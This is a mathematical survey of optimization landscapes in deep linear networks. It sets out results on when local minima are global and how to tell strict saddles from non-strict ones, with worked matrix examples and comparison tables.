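Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, found a simpler proof that needs only X and Y to have full row rank. It compares the deep network with rank-constrained regression and has three steps:

1. In any single weight matrix the loss is ordinary least squares, so its minimisers form a flat set. When a matrix at a local minimum lacks full rank, this set also contains a full-rank matrix, and a small step towards it leaves the loss unchanged. Repeating this for single matrices and then for products leads to a nearby local minimum with the same loss, at which the end-to-end matrix has rank r.
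2. At that point, every nearby matrix of rank at most r is a product of nearby weights. The end-to-end matrix is therefore a local minimum of rank-constrained regression.
3. Rank-constrained regression with squared loss has no bad local minima, so the original point is a global minimum.

This proof allows repeated eigenvalues and more outputs than inputs, but its conditions can still fail on ordinary data. The condition on X is the usual one, that XXᵀ is invertible. The condition on Y fails in a classification problem with one output per class if a class is missing from the training set, because Y then has a row of zeros.

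Kawaguchi's theorem leaves two possibilities for each critical point but no simple way to tell which applies. *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2017) provides a test under nearly the same data conditions, without the limit on the number of outputs. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, a critical point is a global minimum exactly when its end-to-end matrix has rank r. If some hidden layer is narrower than both, the product of the matrices after the narrowest layer must also have columns that span the r leading eigenvectors of Σ.

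In the earlier example with target diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit, the saddle at diag(0, 1) meets the rank requirement but not the second. The test also requires XYᵀ to have full rank. Without that condition, a global minimum can have rank below r, as with the target diag(3, 0) and two hidden units, and the test would wrongly label it a saddle.

The test takes little computation, whereas checking a critical point of a general nonconvex function can be intractable. The test has limited practical value because an explicit formula already gives the best end-to-end matrix for squared loss. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists the rank test alongside Kawaguchi's theorem among the main results on the landscape.

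Zhou and Liang dropped all data conditions and gave recursive formulas for every critical point of a deep linear network. They state in their abstract that linear networks have no bad local minima, but their proof for three or more layers is partial. They showed how to lower the loss from two types of critical point and left the third type open. Their two-layer theorem is complete and was later used in the unconditional proof for deep networks.

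### A proof for wide hidden layers and any smooth convex loss

Laurent and von Brecht, in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved that every local minimum is global by restricting the layer widths instead of the data. Their result holds for any convex differentiable loss, including logistic loss and cross-entropy as well as squared loss. It requires the hidden layers to be all at least as wide as the input, or all at least as wide as the output. In classification, it is enough for each hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are classes.

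The loss is F(W₁, …, W_L) = f(W), where W = W_L⋯W₁ is the end-to-end matrix and f is a convex function that includes the training data. Let G be the gradient of f at W. The theorem states that G = 0 at every local minimum of F. Because f is convex, W then minimises f over all matrices, so the local minimum is global.

Assume that every layer is at least as wide as the input. The other case follows by transposing all the matrices. Let P_k = W_k⋯W₁ be the product of the first k matrices, with P₀ the identity. By the chain rule, the derivative of F with respect to W_k is zero when

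(W_L⋯W_{k+1})ᵀ G P_{k−1}ᵀ = 0.

For the last layer, this equation is GP_{L−1}ᵀ = 0, or equivalently P_{L−1}Gᵀ = 0. In the easy case, the columns of P_{L−1} are linearly independent, so P_{L−1} maps only the zero vector to zero. Every column of Gᵀ must then be zero, so G = 0.

In the hard case, P_{L−1} maps some nonzero input to zero. Here we move to other weights with the same end-to-end matrix and use the equations that hold there.

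1. Let k be the first layer for which P_k maps some nonzero input to zero. For this layer and every later hidden layer j, the rank of P_j is below the number of inputs, and so below the width of layer j. Hence there is a unit vector u_j with u_jᵀP_j = 0. It describes a pattern of hidden activity that is orthogonal to everything the layer produces.

2. The next matrix can respond to this pattern in any way without affecting the output. For each j from k to L − 1, replace W_{j+1} by W_{j+1} + δ_j w_j u_jᵀ, where w_j is any vector and δ_j is a small number. The added term contributes nothing when it multiplies P_j, so the end-to-end matrix stays the same, and so do the loss and G.

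3. If the original point is a local minimum, these new points are local minima too. They have the same loss, and small neighbourhoods around them lie inside the original neighbourhood. All their derivatives must therefore be zero.

4. Consider the derivative with respect to W_k. The columns of P_{k−1} are linearly independent, so the argument from the easy case removes it from the equation. What remains is GᵀW_L⋯W_{k+1} = 0, and this holds for the changed matrices as well as the original ones.

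5. Subtract the equation with the original W_{k+1} from the one with W_{k+1} + δ_k w_k u_kᵀ, keeping the later matrices the same in both. Dividing by δ_k and multiplying on the right by u_k gives GᵀW_L⋯W_{k+2}w_k = 0. Since w_k can be any vector, GᵀW_L⋯W_{k+2} = 0. The matrix W_{k+1} has disappeared from the equation.

6. Repeat step 5 for W_{k+2}, W_{k+3} and so on. After W_L has gone too, the equation is Gᵀ = 0.

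The three-layer network with one unit per layer and loss ½(abc − 1)² illustrates the method. At the origin all three derivatives are zero, but G = −1. Since a is zero, b and c can change without affecting the product. Moving to (0, 0.1, 0.1) leaves the loss at ½, but the derivative with respect to a becomes bcG = −0.01. A small increase in a then lowers the loss, so the origin is not a local minimum.

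The theorem applies only when the loss depends on the weights solely through their product, which excludes weight decay. It also does not guarantee that a minimum exists. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. The theorem then holds trivially because there are no local minima.

### Why the loss must be differentiable

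Laurent and von Brecht also showed that convexity alone is not enough. Their counterexample has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The outer function is

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1,

which is convex but has a kink at x = 0. Its minimum value is −1, which it reaches when x = 0 and y ≥ 1.

Let W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ. The output is (0, 0) and the loss is 0, so this is not a global minimum. If no weight changes by more than ¼, the output is a multiple of a vector whose first entry is at least ¾ and whose second entry is at most ¼ in size. Therefore |y| ≤ ½|x|, and

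f(x, y) = |x| − y ≥ ½|x| ≥ 0.

The point is a bad local minimum. Moving the output straight along the y-axis would lower the loss, but nearby weights can produce only outputs in a narrow double cone around the x-axis. Inside that cone, the increase in |x| raises the loss more than the change in y lowers it. The short argument for the 1989 conjecture fails for the same reason.

The bad local minimum depends on the kink in |x|. If x² replaces |x|, the weights W₁ = δ/2 and W₂ = (1, δ)ᵀ give a loss of δ²/4 − δ²/2, which is negative for every small δ > 0. The bad local minimum disappears because the penalty for moving sideways, δ²/4, is now smaller than the gain, δ²/2.

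Absolute error, a common loss, has the same problem. For a single training example with input 1 and target (0, 1), it is |x| + |1 − y|. For y ≤ 1 this differs from f only by a constant, so it has a bad local minimum at the same weights. The theorem therefore does not cover networks trained on absolute error, even those with wide hidden layers.

The function f must also be convex. With f(x, y) = x² − y², the same weights are a local minimum of the two-layer loss, because x² exceeds y² throughout the cone. The gradient of f vanishes at the origin, as the theorem requires, but the origin is a saddle of f and the loss has no lower bound.

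### Narrow hidden layers with squared loss

Laurent and von Brecht's proof fails when a hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, because G need not be zero even at a global minimum. For the target Y = diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit, the best end-to-end matrix is W = diag(3, 0), and the gradient of ½‖W − Y‖² there is diag(0, −1). Zhang (2019), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, handled this case by applying Laurent and von Brecht's theorem to each half of the network.

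We split the network at its narrowest layer, which has width r, and define A and B as in the short argument. Suppose the weights are at a local minimum.

1. If B stays fixed, the loss is a convex differentiable function of A. The matrices that make up A form a linear network whose narrowest layer is its own input, so the theorem for wide layers applies and the gradient with respect to A is zero. The same reasoning applies to B.
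2. Either G = 0, in which case the point is a global minimum, or both A and B have rank r. To see this, suppose that A had a lower rank and G were not zero. Small changes to the matrices in B could then leave the end-to-end matrix unchanged but make the gradient with respect to A nonzero. The changed point would still be a local minimum, which contradicts step 1.
3. If A and B have rank r, changing W_L alone can produce every small change in A, and changing W₁ alone can produce every small change in B. The pair (A, B) is therefore a local minimum of the two-layer loss.

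Step 3 closes the gap in the short argument. For squared loss, Zhou and Liang's two-layer theorem has no conditions on the data, so the deep network has no bad local minima for any X, Y and widths. Zhang describes this as the first unconditional proof. The proof also covers a sum of several linear networks that share an input and output.

With losses other than squared loss, a narrow hidden layer can allow bad local minima. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) notes that we should expect no bad local minima only when the loss is squared loss or the network can express every linear map. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) gives the same two cases.

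| Result | Loss | Widths | Data | Conclusion for deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi | squared | any, but no more outputs than inputs | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, distinct eigenvalues | local minima are global, other critical points are saddles |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | squared | any | X and Y of full row rank | local minima are global |
| Yun and colleagues | squared | any | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, distinct eigenvalues | rank test separates global minima from saddles |
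| Zhou and Liang | squared | any | none | formulas for all critical points, a way down from two types |
| Laurent and von Brecht | convex, differentiable | hidden layers at least as wide as the input, or as the output | none | local minima are global |
| Zhang | squared | any | none | local minima are global |

One published claim contradicts the last row. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn state that when Y lacks full rank, some deep linear networks with squared loss have bad local minima if one hidden layer is narrower than the input and a later one is narrower than the output. Achour and colleagues repeat the claim in their review of earlier work.

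The simplest example offered for it has X = I, Y = diag(0, 1), W₃ = (1, 0)ᵀ, W₂ = 0 and W₁ = (1, 0), where the squared error is 1. But this point is not a local minimum. With W₃ = (1, b)ᵀ, W₂ = c and W₁ = (1, e), the squared error becomes

1 − 2bce + c²(1 + b²)(1 + e²).

For b = e = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this is about 0.9999. Setting b = e = t and c = t² gives an error of roughly 1 − t⁴, so some weights arbitrarily close to the point have lower error. Along every straight line through the point, the error at first either rises or stays constant, and only a curved path lowers it immediately.

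### Why these theorems do not settle the question of saddles

Step 3 of the proof for wide layers uses the assumption of a local minimum to show that the changed weights are still critical points. This can fail at a saddle. In the example with loss ½(abc − 1)², the origin is a critical point but (0, 0.1, 0.1) is not, although both have the same end-to-end matrix. This failure proves that the origin is not a local minimum, but gives no information about its Hessian.

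The easy case does not use that assumption. Any critical point is a global minimum if all layers are at least as wide as the input and the columns of P_{L−1} are linearly independent. Saddles can therefore occur only where the early layers have lost rank. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) extends this into a check for global minima in wide linear networks with differentiable losses whose own critical points are all global minima. In this setting, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle, which may be strict or non-strict.

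Depth makes this distinction important. With three or more layers, the Hessian at zero weights is the zero matrix for any data, as in the ½(abc − 1)² example. In a network with one unit per layer, target 1 and all weights equal to 0.1, the derivative with respect to each weight is about −0.01 at depth three and about −10⁻⁹ at depth ten. Every local minimum is global at both depths, but gradient descent with the same step size would take far longer to leave this region in the deeper network.

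## Testing whether the layered form itself adds bad minima

The loss ½(abc − 1)² has a critical point at zero weights. As a function of the product w = abc, however, it is ½(w − 1)², which has slope −1 at w = 0. The critical point therefore comes from multiplying the weights and not from the squared error. The loss of any linear network splits in the same way:

F(W₁, …, W_L) = f(μ(W₁, …, W_L)), with μ(W₁, …, W_L) = W_L⋯W₁.

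Here μ is the map from the weights to the end-to-end matrix, and f is the loss as a function of that matrix. The possible end-to-end matrices form the set M_r of matrices with rank at most r, the bottleneck width. If F has a bad local minimum, f may already have it on M_r, or μ may create it.

Smooth maps can create bad local minima. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, illustrate this with a curve that crosses itself. The point (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through the origin at t = −1 and again at t = 1. Along the curve, the loss −x − y equals −(t − 1)(t + 1)², which has a local minimum at t = −1 but a slope of −4 at t = 1. Gradient descent on t can get stuck at t = −1 even though the other branch of the curve leads down from the origin.

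### Pure and spurious critical points

Trager and colleagues call a critical point of F pure if its end-to-end matrix is also a critical point of f restricted to M_r, and spurious if it isn't. A spurious critical point is therefore an artefact of the map μ, regardless of its loss. The more common term "spurious local minimum" does depend on the loss, since it means a bad local minimum.

For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and let the loss be ½‖W₂W₁ − I‖². At the end-to-end matrix diag(1, 0), the gradient of f is G = diag(0, −1), so this matrix is not a critical point of f. The derivatives of F are GW₁ᵀ with respect to W₂ and W₂ᵀG with respect to W₁. Both are zero when W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 0), so these weights are a spurious critical point. If W₂ = diag(1, 0) and W₁ = I, the end-to-end matrix is the same, but the derivative with respect to W₂ is G, so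 gradient descent can continue.

The two settings differ in how the product responds to small changes in the weights. To first order, the product changes by Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁. This change can be any 2×2 matrix when W₁ = I, but its lower right entry is always zero when W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 0), and f has a nonzero slope only in that entry.

Trager and colleagues show that a critical point is pure if these first-order changes fill the whole tangent space of M_r. If some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, they fill it exactly when the end-to-end matrix has rank r. Otherwise, the condition is that at every hidden layer, either the product of the matrices after it has rank d_L or the product of the matrices before it has rank d₀.

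A pure critical point stays critical however the network splits the product matrix between its layers. In the earlier example with target diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit, the critical points with product diag(0, 1) are pure, so every pair of weights with this product is critical. The critical points whose product is the zero matrix are spurious.

Trager and colleagues then adapted Zhang's argument from the previous section to show that a critical point is a saddle if its end-to-end matrix has rank below r and G is not zero. There are weights arbitrarily close to such a point that have the same end-to-end matrix but a nonzero gradient of F.

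If f is smooth and convex, G = 0 only at a global minimum. Every bad local minimum of F is therefore pure and has an end-to-end matrix of rank r. So F has a bad local minimum exactly when f has one on M_r, which means that for smooth convex losses the layers add no bad local minima, whatever the depth and widths. Without smoothness, the layers can create a bad local minimum, as in the previous section's counterexample, which has a kink at x = 0.

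### Two separate reasons for the absence of bad minima

An architecture is expressive if it can represent every linear map. M_r is then the space of all matrices, where a convex function has no bad local minima. This gives another proof of the Laurent–von Brecht theorem. For networks with a single output and a smooth convex loss, Trager and colleagues also prove that every critical point where the network computes a nonzero map is a global minimum.

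In a bottleneck architecture, some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, so M_r is not convex. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) have rank one, but the matrix halfway between them has rank two. A convex f may therefore have bad local minima on M_r. Squared error has none because low-rank matrices have a special property under the Frobenius norm, but a small change to the loss can destroy that property.

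### A bad local minimum from unequal weighting

Suppose a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has to fit the target diag(1, 0.8), with loss

f(W) = (w₁₁ − 1)² + (w₂₂ − 0.8)² + c(w₁₂² + w₂₁²).

The loss is ordinary squared error when c = 1 and counts off-diagonal errors twice when c = 2. It is smooth and convex in both cases. Its value is 0.64 at diag(1, 0) and 1 at diag(0, 0.8), so diag(0, 0.8) is not a global minimum.

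To see whether it is a local minimum, write w₁₂ = x, w₂₁ = y and w₂₂ = 0.8 + s for a nearby matrix. Rank one requires w₁₁w₂₂ = w₁₂w₂₁, so w₁₁ = xy/(0.8 + s), and the loss is

(xy/(0.8 + s) − 1)² + s² + c(x² + y²).

The first-order calculation is short. At diag(0, 0.8), the gradient of f is −2 in the top left entry and zero elsewhere, so only a change in w₁₁ could affect the loss to first order. But w₁₁ is a product of two small numbers and has no first-order part. The point is therefore critical for every c, and the second-order terms decide its type. They change the loss by

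s² + c(x² + y²) − 2.5xy.

Along x = y = t, this is (2c − 2.5)t². With equal weighting (c = 1) it equals −0.5t², so diag(0, 0.8) is a saddle. With c = 2 it equals 1.5t². Since xy is at most (x² + y²)/2, the second-order change with c = 2 is at least s² + 0.75(x² + y²) in every direction. So diag(0, 0.8) is a bad local minimum, and all weights with this product are bad local minima of the network's loss.

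The size of the barrier can also be calculated. Let p and q be the diagonal entries of a rank-one matrix, both nonnegative. The off-diagonal entries have product pq, so the sum of their squares is at least 2pq. The lowest possible loss for this diagonal is therefore

(p − 1)² + (q − 0.8)² + 2cpq.

With c = 1, this equals (p + q)² − 2p − 1.6q + 1.64. Starting from diag(0, 0.8), increasing p and decreasing q by the same amount keeps the squared term fixed and steadily lowers the loss. With c = 2, the larger product term creates a ridge between the two minima. The lowest point on the ridge is p = 0.2, q = 0.4, where the loss is 1.12, and every path of rank-one matrices from diag(0, 0.8) to diag(1, 0) must reach a loss of at least 1.12.

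If the target is diag(1, τ) with τ between 0 and 1, the same calculation shows that diag(0, τ) is a bad local minimum when c > 1/τ. This can't happen with equal weighting (c = 1), because 1/τ is greater than 1. With c = 2, it happens when τ exceeds 0.5.

Some unequal weightings are harmless. If the weight on each entry is a row factor times a column factor, rescaling the rows and columns of W turns the loss into ordinary squared error without changing the rank. The weights 1, 2, 2 and 1 in this example do not factor this way.

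### What is special about squared error

Trager and colleagues compare low-rank approximation with finding the closest point on a curve to a target. On a circle, the distance to any target other than the centre has one minimum and one maximum. On an ellipse, the distance has two local minima and two local maxima if the target is inside a diamond-shaped region around the centre, and one of each if it is outside.

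Critical points can appear or disappear only when the target crosses a boundary where some of them merge. For the ellipse, this boundary is a closed curve that divides the plane into two regions, but for the circle it shrinks to a single point, which doesn't divide the plane. Low-rank matrices with the Frobenius norm behave like the circle. Their critical points merge only for targets with two equal singular values, and these targets form a set with two dimensions fewer than the space of all targets. A moving target can go around this set, so the number and types of critical points are the same for almost every target.

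Most other quadratic losses behave like the ellipse. In the rank-one experiment from the first section, Trager and colleagues drew 2,000 random pairs of a quadratic loss and a 3×3 target. They found more than one local minimum in 1,403 cases and four local minima in 33. The experiment is small, and random integer coefficients do not represent the losses used in practice, but it shows that bad local minima are common when a bottleneck is combined with a quadratic loss other than the usual one.

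### When local minima carry over for every loss

The result that layers add no bad local minima requires a smooth convex loss. A stronger property is that, for every continuous loss, a local minimum over the weights gives a local minimum over M_r. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn showed in 2018 that local openness, introduced in the previous section, is enough to guarantee this. If matrices in M_r with lower loss lay arbitrarily close to the end-to-end matrix, nearby weights would produce them, so the original weights would not be a local minimum.

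Levin and colleagues proved the converse, that wherever μ is not open, there is a smooth loss for which the weights are a local minimum but the end-to-end matrix is not. The layered form can therefore add a bad local minimum exactly where μ is not open, and this depends only on μ, not on the loss. The previous section gave one such loss, x² − y², which has a saddle at the origin although the two-layer network has a local minimum at W₁ = 0, W₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ. The loss in such an example can be smooth or convex, but Trager and colleagues showed that it cannot be both.

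For a two-layer network with a bottleneck, the map is open exactly where W₂, W₁ and W₂W₁ all have the same rank. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn had already found an equivalent condition, which requires that W₂ and W₁ have equal rank and that W₂ sends no nonzero vector in the column space of W₁ to zero.

The result of this test can differ between weights that compute the same function. Suppose a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs computes the zero map.

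- If W₂ = (1, 0)ᵀ and W₁ = (0, 0), the map is not open, for the reason given in the previous section: no small change to the weights produces diag(0, ε) with ε > 0.
- If both matrices are zero, the map is open. Every small rank-one matrix σuvᵀ, with u and v unit vectors, is the product of √σ u and √σ vᵀ, which are also small.

Balanced factors, for which W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, always pass the test. In *Finding stationary points on bounded-rank matrices* (2021), Levin, Kileel and Boumal used this fact to design an algorithm that rebalances the factors after every step. Rebalancing leaves the product and the loss unchanged, and it keeps the factors bounded as long as their product is bounded. If the algorithm converges to a local minimum over the factors, the product is a local minimum over M_r.

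The openness test also applies to other ways of writing a low-rank matrix, such as U diag(σ)Vᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns. Levin and colleagues show that this map is open only where the absolute values of the σᵢ are distinct and nonzero. If a symmetric matrix M replaces diag(σ), the map is open wherever M is positive definite. They use this difference to explain an earlier experiment on filling in the missing entries of a matrix, in which gradient descent got stuck at a suboptimal point with the diagonal form but not with the symmetric one.

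### Second-order critical points with two factors

Guarantees for algorithms usually concern critical points, not local minima, so it also helps to know what a critical point of F implies about f. A matrix is stationary for f on M_r if no direction that stays within M_r lowers f to first order. For a matrix of rank r, this means it is a critical point of f restricted to M_r. For a matrix of lower rank, adding any small rank-one matrix keeps the rank at most r, so the slope of f must be zero in every rank-one direction, which requires G = 0.

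An ordinary critical point of F need not give a stationary point of f. If W₁ and W₂ are both zero, for example, the gradient of F is zero for every differentiable loss. Levin and colleagues say that the map satisfies "2 ⇒ 1" if, for every twice-differentiable loss, each second-order critical point of F gives a stationary point of f. With two factors, the map has this property at all weights.

When W₂W₁ has rank r, a zero gradient is already enough. When the rank is lower, either the columns of W₂ or the rows of W₁ are linearly dependent, and the earlier construction for a missing rank in two-layer networks works for any twice-differentiable loss. In that construction, the second derivative of F depends on the number α only through a term proportional to α. Unless G = 0, a suitable choice of direction and α therefore makes it negative.

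This proof does not use convexity. If f is also convex, G = 0 implies a global minimum, so expressive two-layer networks have no bad local minima and no non-strict saddles for any twice-differentiable convex loss, including cross-entropy. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn had already proved the low-rank case, that with a convex loss every critical point whose end-to-end matrix has rank below r is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. In a two-layer network with a bottleneck, the end-to-end matrix at a second-order critical point that is not a global minimum must have rank exactly r, as diag(0, 0.8) does in the weighted example.

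It might seem safer to avoid the factors and search M_r directly, but this has a difficulty of its own. *Finding stationary points on bounded-rank matrices* gives an example with 3×3 matrices of rank at most two. The algorithm follows the steepest available direction within M₂ and produces the matrices

diag(1 + (−0.6)ᵏ, 0.6ᵏ, 0), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The loss would fall if the last diagonal entry increased, but each of these matrices already has rank two, so changing that entry alone would raise the rank to three. The slope in the available directions shrinks to zero, and the algorithm appears to converge. But the limit, diag(1, 0, 0), has rank one, so its last entry can increase and the limit is not stationary. With two factors, by contrast, an algorithm that converges to a second-order critical point always gives a stationary matrix.

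### Why the guarantee fails with three or more factors

In a deeper network, each term in the first derivative of W_L⋯W₁ replaces one matrix with its change, and each term in the second derivative replaces two. If three of the matrices are zero, every term still contains at least one zero matrix, so both derivatives of the product vanish. These weights are therefore a second-order critical point for every twice-differentiable loss, even though their product, the zero matrix, is stationary only if G = 0 there. Levin and colleagues prove that "2 ⇒ 1" fails at such weights for this reason.

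They conclude that guarantees for deep linear networks must use the structure of the particular loss. Even with squared error, a network with three or more layers has a non-strict saddle where all weights are zero, unless YXᵀ = 0. A proof that an algorithm finds a global minimum must therefore also show how the algorithm avoids or leaves such points.

The result of Trager and colleagues holds at every depth, so with a smooth convex loss, extra layers can add non-strict saddles but no bad local minima. Higher derivatives may reveal these saddles, as the third-order term does for ½(abc − 1)² at the origin. Levin and colleagues leave open whether, for a product of k factors, checking derivatives up to order k is always enough to ensure that the end-to-end matrix is stationary.

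## Telling strict from non-strict saddles in deep linear networks

The loss ½(abc − 1)² of a three-layer network with one unit per layer has a critical point wherever at least two of the three weights are zero. These points form the three coordinate axes. The loss is ½ and the end-to-end matrix is zero at all of them, but their Hessians differ. At the origin the Hessian is zero. At (t, 0, 0) with t ≠ 0, the mixed second derivative in b and c is −t and all other second derivatives are zero, so the eigenvalues are t, −t and 0.

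Every point on the axes except the origin is therefore a strict saddle, and these strict saddles come arbitrarily close to the non-strict saddle at the origin. From (t, 0, 0) with t > 0, setting b = c = s lowers the loss by about ts², while from the origin, setting a = b = c = s lowers it by only about s³. For s = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.01 from (1, 0, 0) and about 0.001 from the origin.

A strict and a non-strict saddle can have the same loss and end-to-end matrix, so a test for strictness has to use the individual weight matrices. Achour and colleagues published such a test in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, completing the classification of critical points, up to second order, for linear networks of any depth with squared loss.

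### Which eigenvectors the network keeps

The classification makes the same assumptions as Kawaguchi's theorem: XXᵀ is invertible, XYᵀ has full rank, Σ has distinct eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > …, and there are no more outputs than inputs. The hidden layers can have any widths. The loss has no penalty term, because weight decay changes the critical points. A later section covers weight decay.

The two-layer formulas for the loss and for the end-to-end matrix, W = U_J U_Jᵀ W*, also hold at the critical points of deeper networks. Under these assumptions, the set J of eigenvectors that the network keeps is unique, and its size k is the rank of W. Achour and colleagues show that every set J with at most r elements occurs at some critical point, where r is the bottleneck width.

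If J is anything other than {1, …, k}, the network keeps one eigenvector while discarding another with a larger eigenvalue, and the point is a strict saddle at any depth. *Learning deep linear neural networks* gives a short proof. In rank-constrained regression, exchanging the weaker eigenvector for the stronger one gives negative curvature, and the initial direction of that exchange has the form WA + BW for some matrices A and B. A deep network can move in this direction by changing only its first and last matrices:

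(W_L + tBW_L) W_{L−1}⋯W₂ (W₁ + tW₁A) = (I + tB) W (I + tA).

The middle layers stay fixed, so their number makes no difference. *Learning deep linear neural networks* proves this step assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible.

A non-strict saddle can therefore occur only where W has some rank k below r and solves the regression problem constrained to rank k. The loss at a non-strict saddle can take only r values, one for each k from 0 to r − 1. For example, a network with ten outputs and no narrower layer has 1,024 possible sets J, but only ten of them can belong to non-strict saddles.

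### Pivots and complementary blocks

The remaining critical points have J = {1, …, k} with k < r. Exchanging eigenvectors cannot lower the loss at these points, so the loss can fall only if the rank of the end-to-end matrix increases. Such a point is a strict saddle if increasing the rank lowers the loss at second order.

Second-order terms in the product come from changing two weight matrices at once. Achour and colleagues call a pair of layers (i, j) with i > j a pivot. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes to the two matrices, the second-order term in the product is

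W_L⋯W_{i+1} Δᵢ (W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1}) Δⱼ W_{j−1}⋯W₁.

Suppose we arrange the weight matrices in a cycle, with XYᵀ between W₁ and W_L. Removing Wᵢ and Wⱼ cuts the cycle into two products, which are the complementary blocks of the pivot:

- the inner block, W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1};
- the outer block, W_{j−1}⋯W₁ XYᵀ W_L⋯W_{i+1}.

If the two layers are adjacent, the inner block is the identity matrix. If they are the first and last layers, the outer block is XYᵀ.

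Both blocks have rank at least k at every critical point. If the inner block has a higher rank, the layers between j and i can transmit more than the k components already in use. If the outer block has a higher rank, the layers outside the pair connect to a part of the target that the network does not yet fit. A second-order gain in rank requires both blocks to have rank above k.

A pivot is tightened if at least one of its blocks has rank exactly k, and a critical point is tightened if all its pivots are. Achour and colleagues prove that a critical point with J = {1, …, k} and k < r is a non-strict saddle if it is tightened and a strict saddle if it is not.

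The proof of strictness starts from a pivot that is not tightened and constructs a direction that depends on a number β. Along this direction, the second-order change in the loss is aβ² + cβ, with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0, which is negative for some β. The construction for a missing rank in two-layer networks is similar. At a tightened point, the second-order change can be written as a sum of squares, so no direction has negative curvature.

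### A checklist for a given critical point

The classification gives the following procedure:

1. Check the assumptions on the data and confirm that the gradient is zero.
2. Compute the end-to-end matrix W and its rank k. The set J consists of the indices i for which uᵢᵀW is not zero.
3. If J is not {1, …, k}, the point is a strict saddle.
4. If J = {1, …, k} and k = r, the point is a global minimum.
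5. If k < r, compute the ranks of both blocks for each of the L(L − 1)/2 pivots. If both ranks exceed k for any pivot, the point is a strict saddle.
6. If no such pivot exists, the point is a non-strict saddle.

Two shortcuts often make step 5 unnecessary. If W_{L−1}⋯W₂ has rank above k, the saddle is strict. The pivot (L, 1) is not tightened in this case, because its outer block XYᵀ has rank at least r. If three of the weight matrices have rank exactly k, the saddle is non-strict. A pivot removes only two matrices from the cycle, so at least one of these three remains in a block and limits that block's rank to k.

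Three matrices of rank k are sufficient to tighten every pivot, but not necessary. One counterexample is a four-layer network with identity input, target diag(3, 1), W₄ = W₁ = 0, W₃ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1). Only two of the matrices have rank k = 0, but W₃W₂ = 0, so the pivot (4, 1) is tightened. Every other pivot has W₄ or W₁ in one of its blocks, so that block is zero and the pivot is tightened too. The point is therefore a non-strict saddle, and its Hessian is the zero matrix.

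A two-layer network has only the pivot (2, 1). Its inner block is the identity matrix of size d₁, and its outer block is XYᵀ. Both have rank at least r, so the pivot is not tightened when k < r, and all saddles are strict. With three or more layers, Achour and colleagues construct both a strict and a non-strict saddle for every k < r.

If XYᵀ lacks full rank, the checklist can misclassify a global minimum as a non-strict saddle, for the same reason that the rank test of Yun and colleagues fails. The limit on the number of outputs is less restrictive, because if there are more outputs than inputs, we can absorb the input covariance into W₁ and transpose all the matrices. This swaps inputs and outputs without changing the signs of the Hessian eigenvalues.

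### The same matrix at a strict and a non-strict saddle

A three-layer network with two units in every layer, identity input and target diag(3, 1) has Σ = diag(9, 1) and r = 2. Let W₃ = diag(3, 0) and W₁ = diag(1, 0), and compare W₂ = I with W₂ = diag(1, 0). In both cases, the end-to-end matrix is diag(3, 0), the error is diag(0, −1) and the loss is 0.5. All three derivatives vanish because W₃ and W₁ are zero in the second coordinate, where the error lies.

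The network keeps the eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, so J = {1} and k = 1. The checklist therefore reaches step 5:

| Pivot | Inner block | Outer block | Ranks if W₂ = I | Ranks if W₂ = diag(1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | I | W₁XYᵀ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (2, 1) | I | XYᵀW₃ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (3, 1) | W₂ | XYᵀ | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

When W₂ = I, both blocks of the pivot (3, 1) have rank 2, so the saddle is strict. When W₂ = diag(1, 0), every pivot has a block of rank 1, so the saddle is non-strict.

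A direct calculation confirms this. For W₂ = I, change the other two matrices to diag(3, s) and diag(1, s). The end-to-end matrix becomes diag(3, s²), and the loss is

½(1 − s²)² = ½ − s² + ½s⁴.

For W₂ = diag(1, 0), the same change has no effect on the product, because W₂ blocks the second coordinate. All three matrices have to change. With diag(3, s), diag(1, s) and diag(1, s), the end-to-end matrix is diag(3, s³), and the loss is

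½(1 − s³)² = ½ − s³ + ½s⁶.

For s = 0.01, the loss falls by about one ten-thousandth in the strict case and by one millionth in the non-strict case.

The full Hessian shows why no other direction does better in the non-strict case. Let p be the change in the lower left entry of W₃, q the change in the upper right entry of W₁, and e the first-order change in the upper left entry of the end-to-end matrix. The second-order change in the loss is

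½[(p − q)² + 8q² + e²],

which is never negative. The 8 is the difference between the eigenvalue that the network keeps, 9, and the one it leaves out, 1. If the network had kept the weaker eigenvector, this term would have the opposite sign and the saddle would be strict.

With W₂ = I, there is one more term, −xy, where x and y are the changes in the lower right entries of W₃ and W₁. The Hessian eigenvalues for the 12 weights are therefore nearly the same at the two saddles:

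| W₂ | Hessian eigenvalues | Lowest-order descent |
|---|---|---|
| I | 19, 9.12, 1, 0.88, −1 and seven zeros | quadratic |
| diag(1, 0) | 19, 9.12, 0.88 and nine zeros | cubic |

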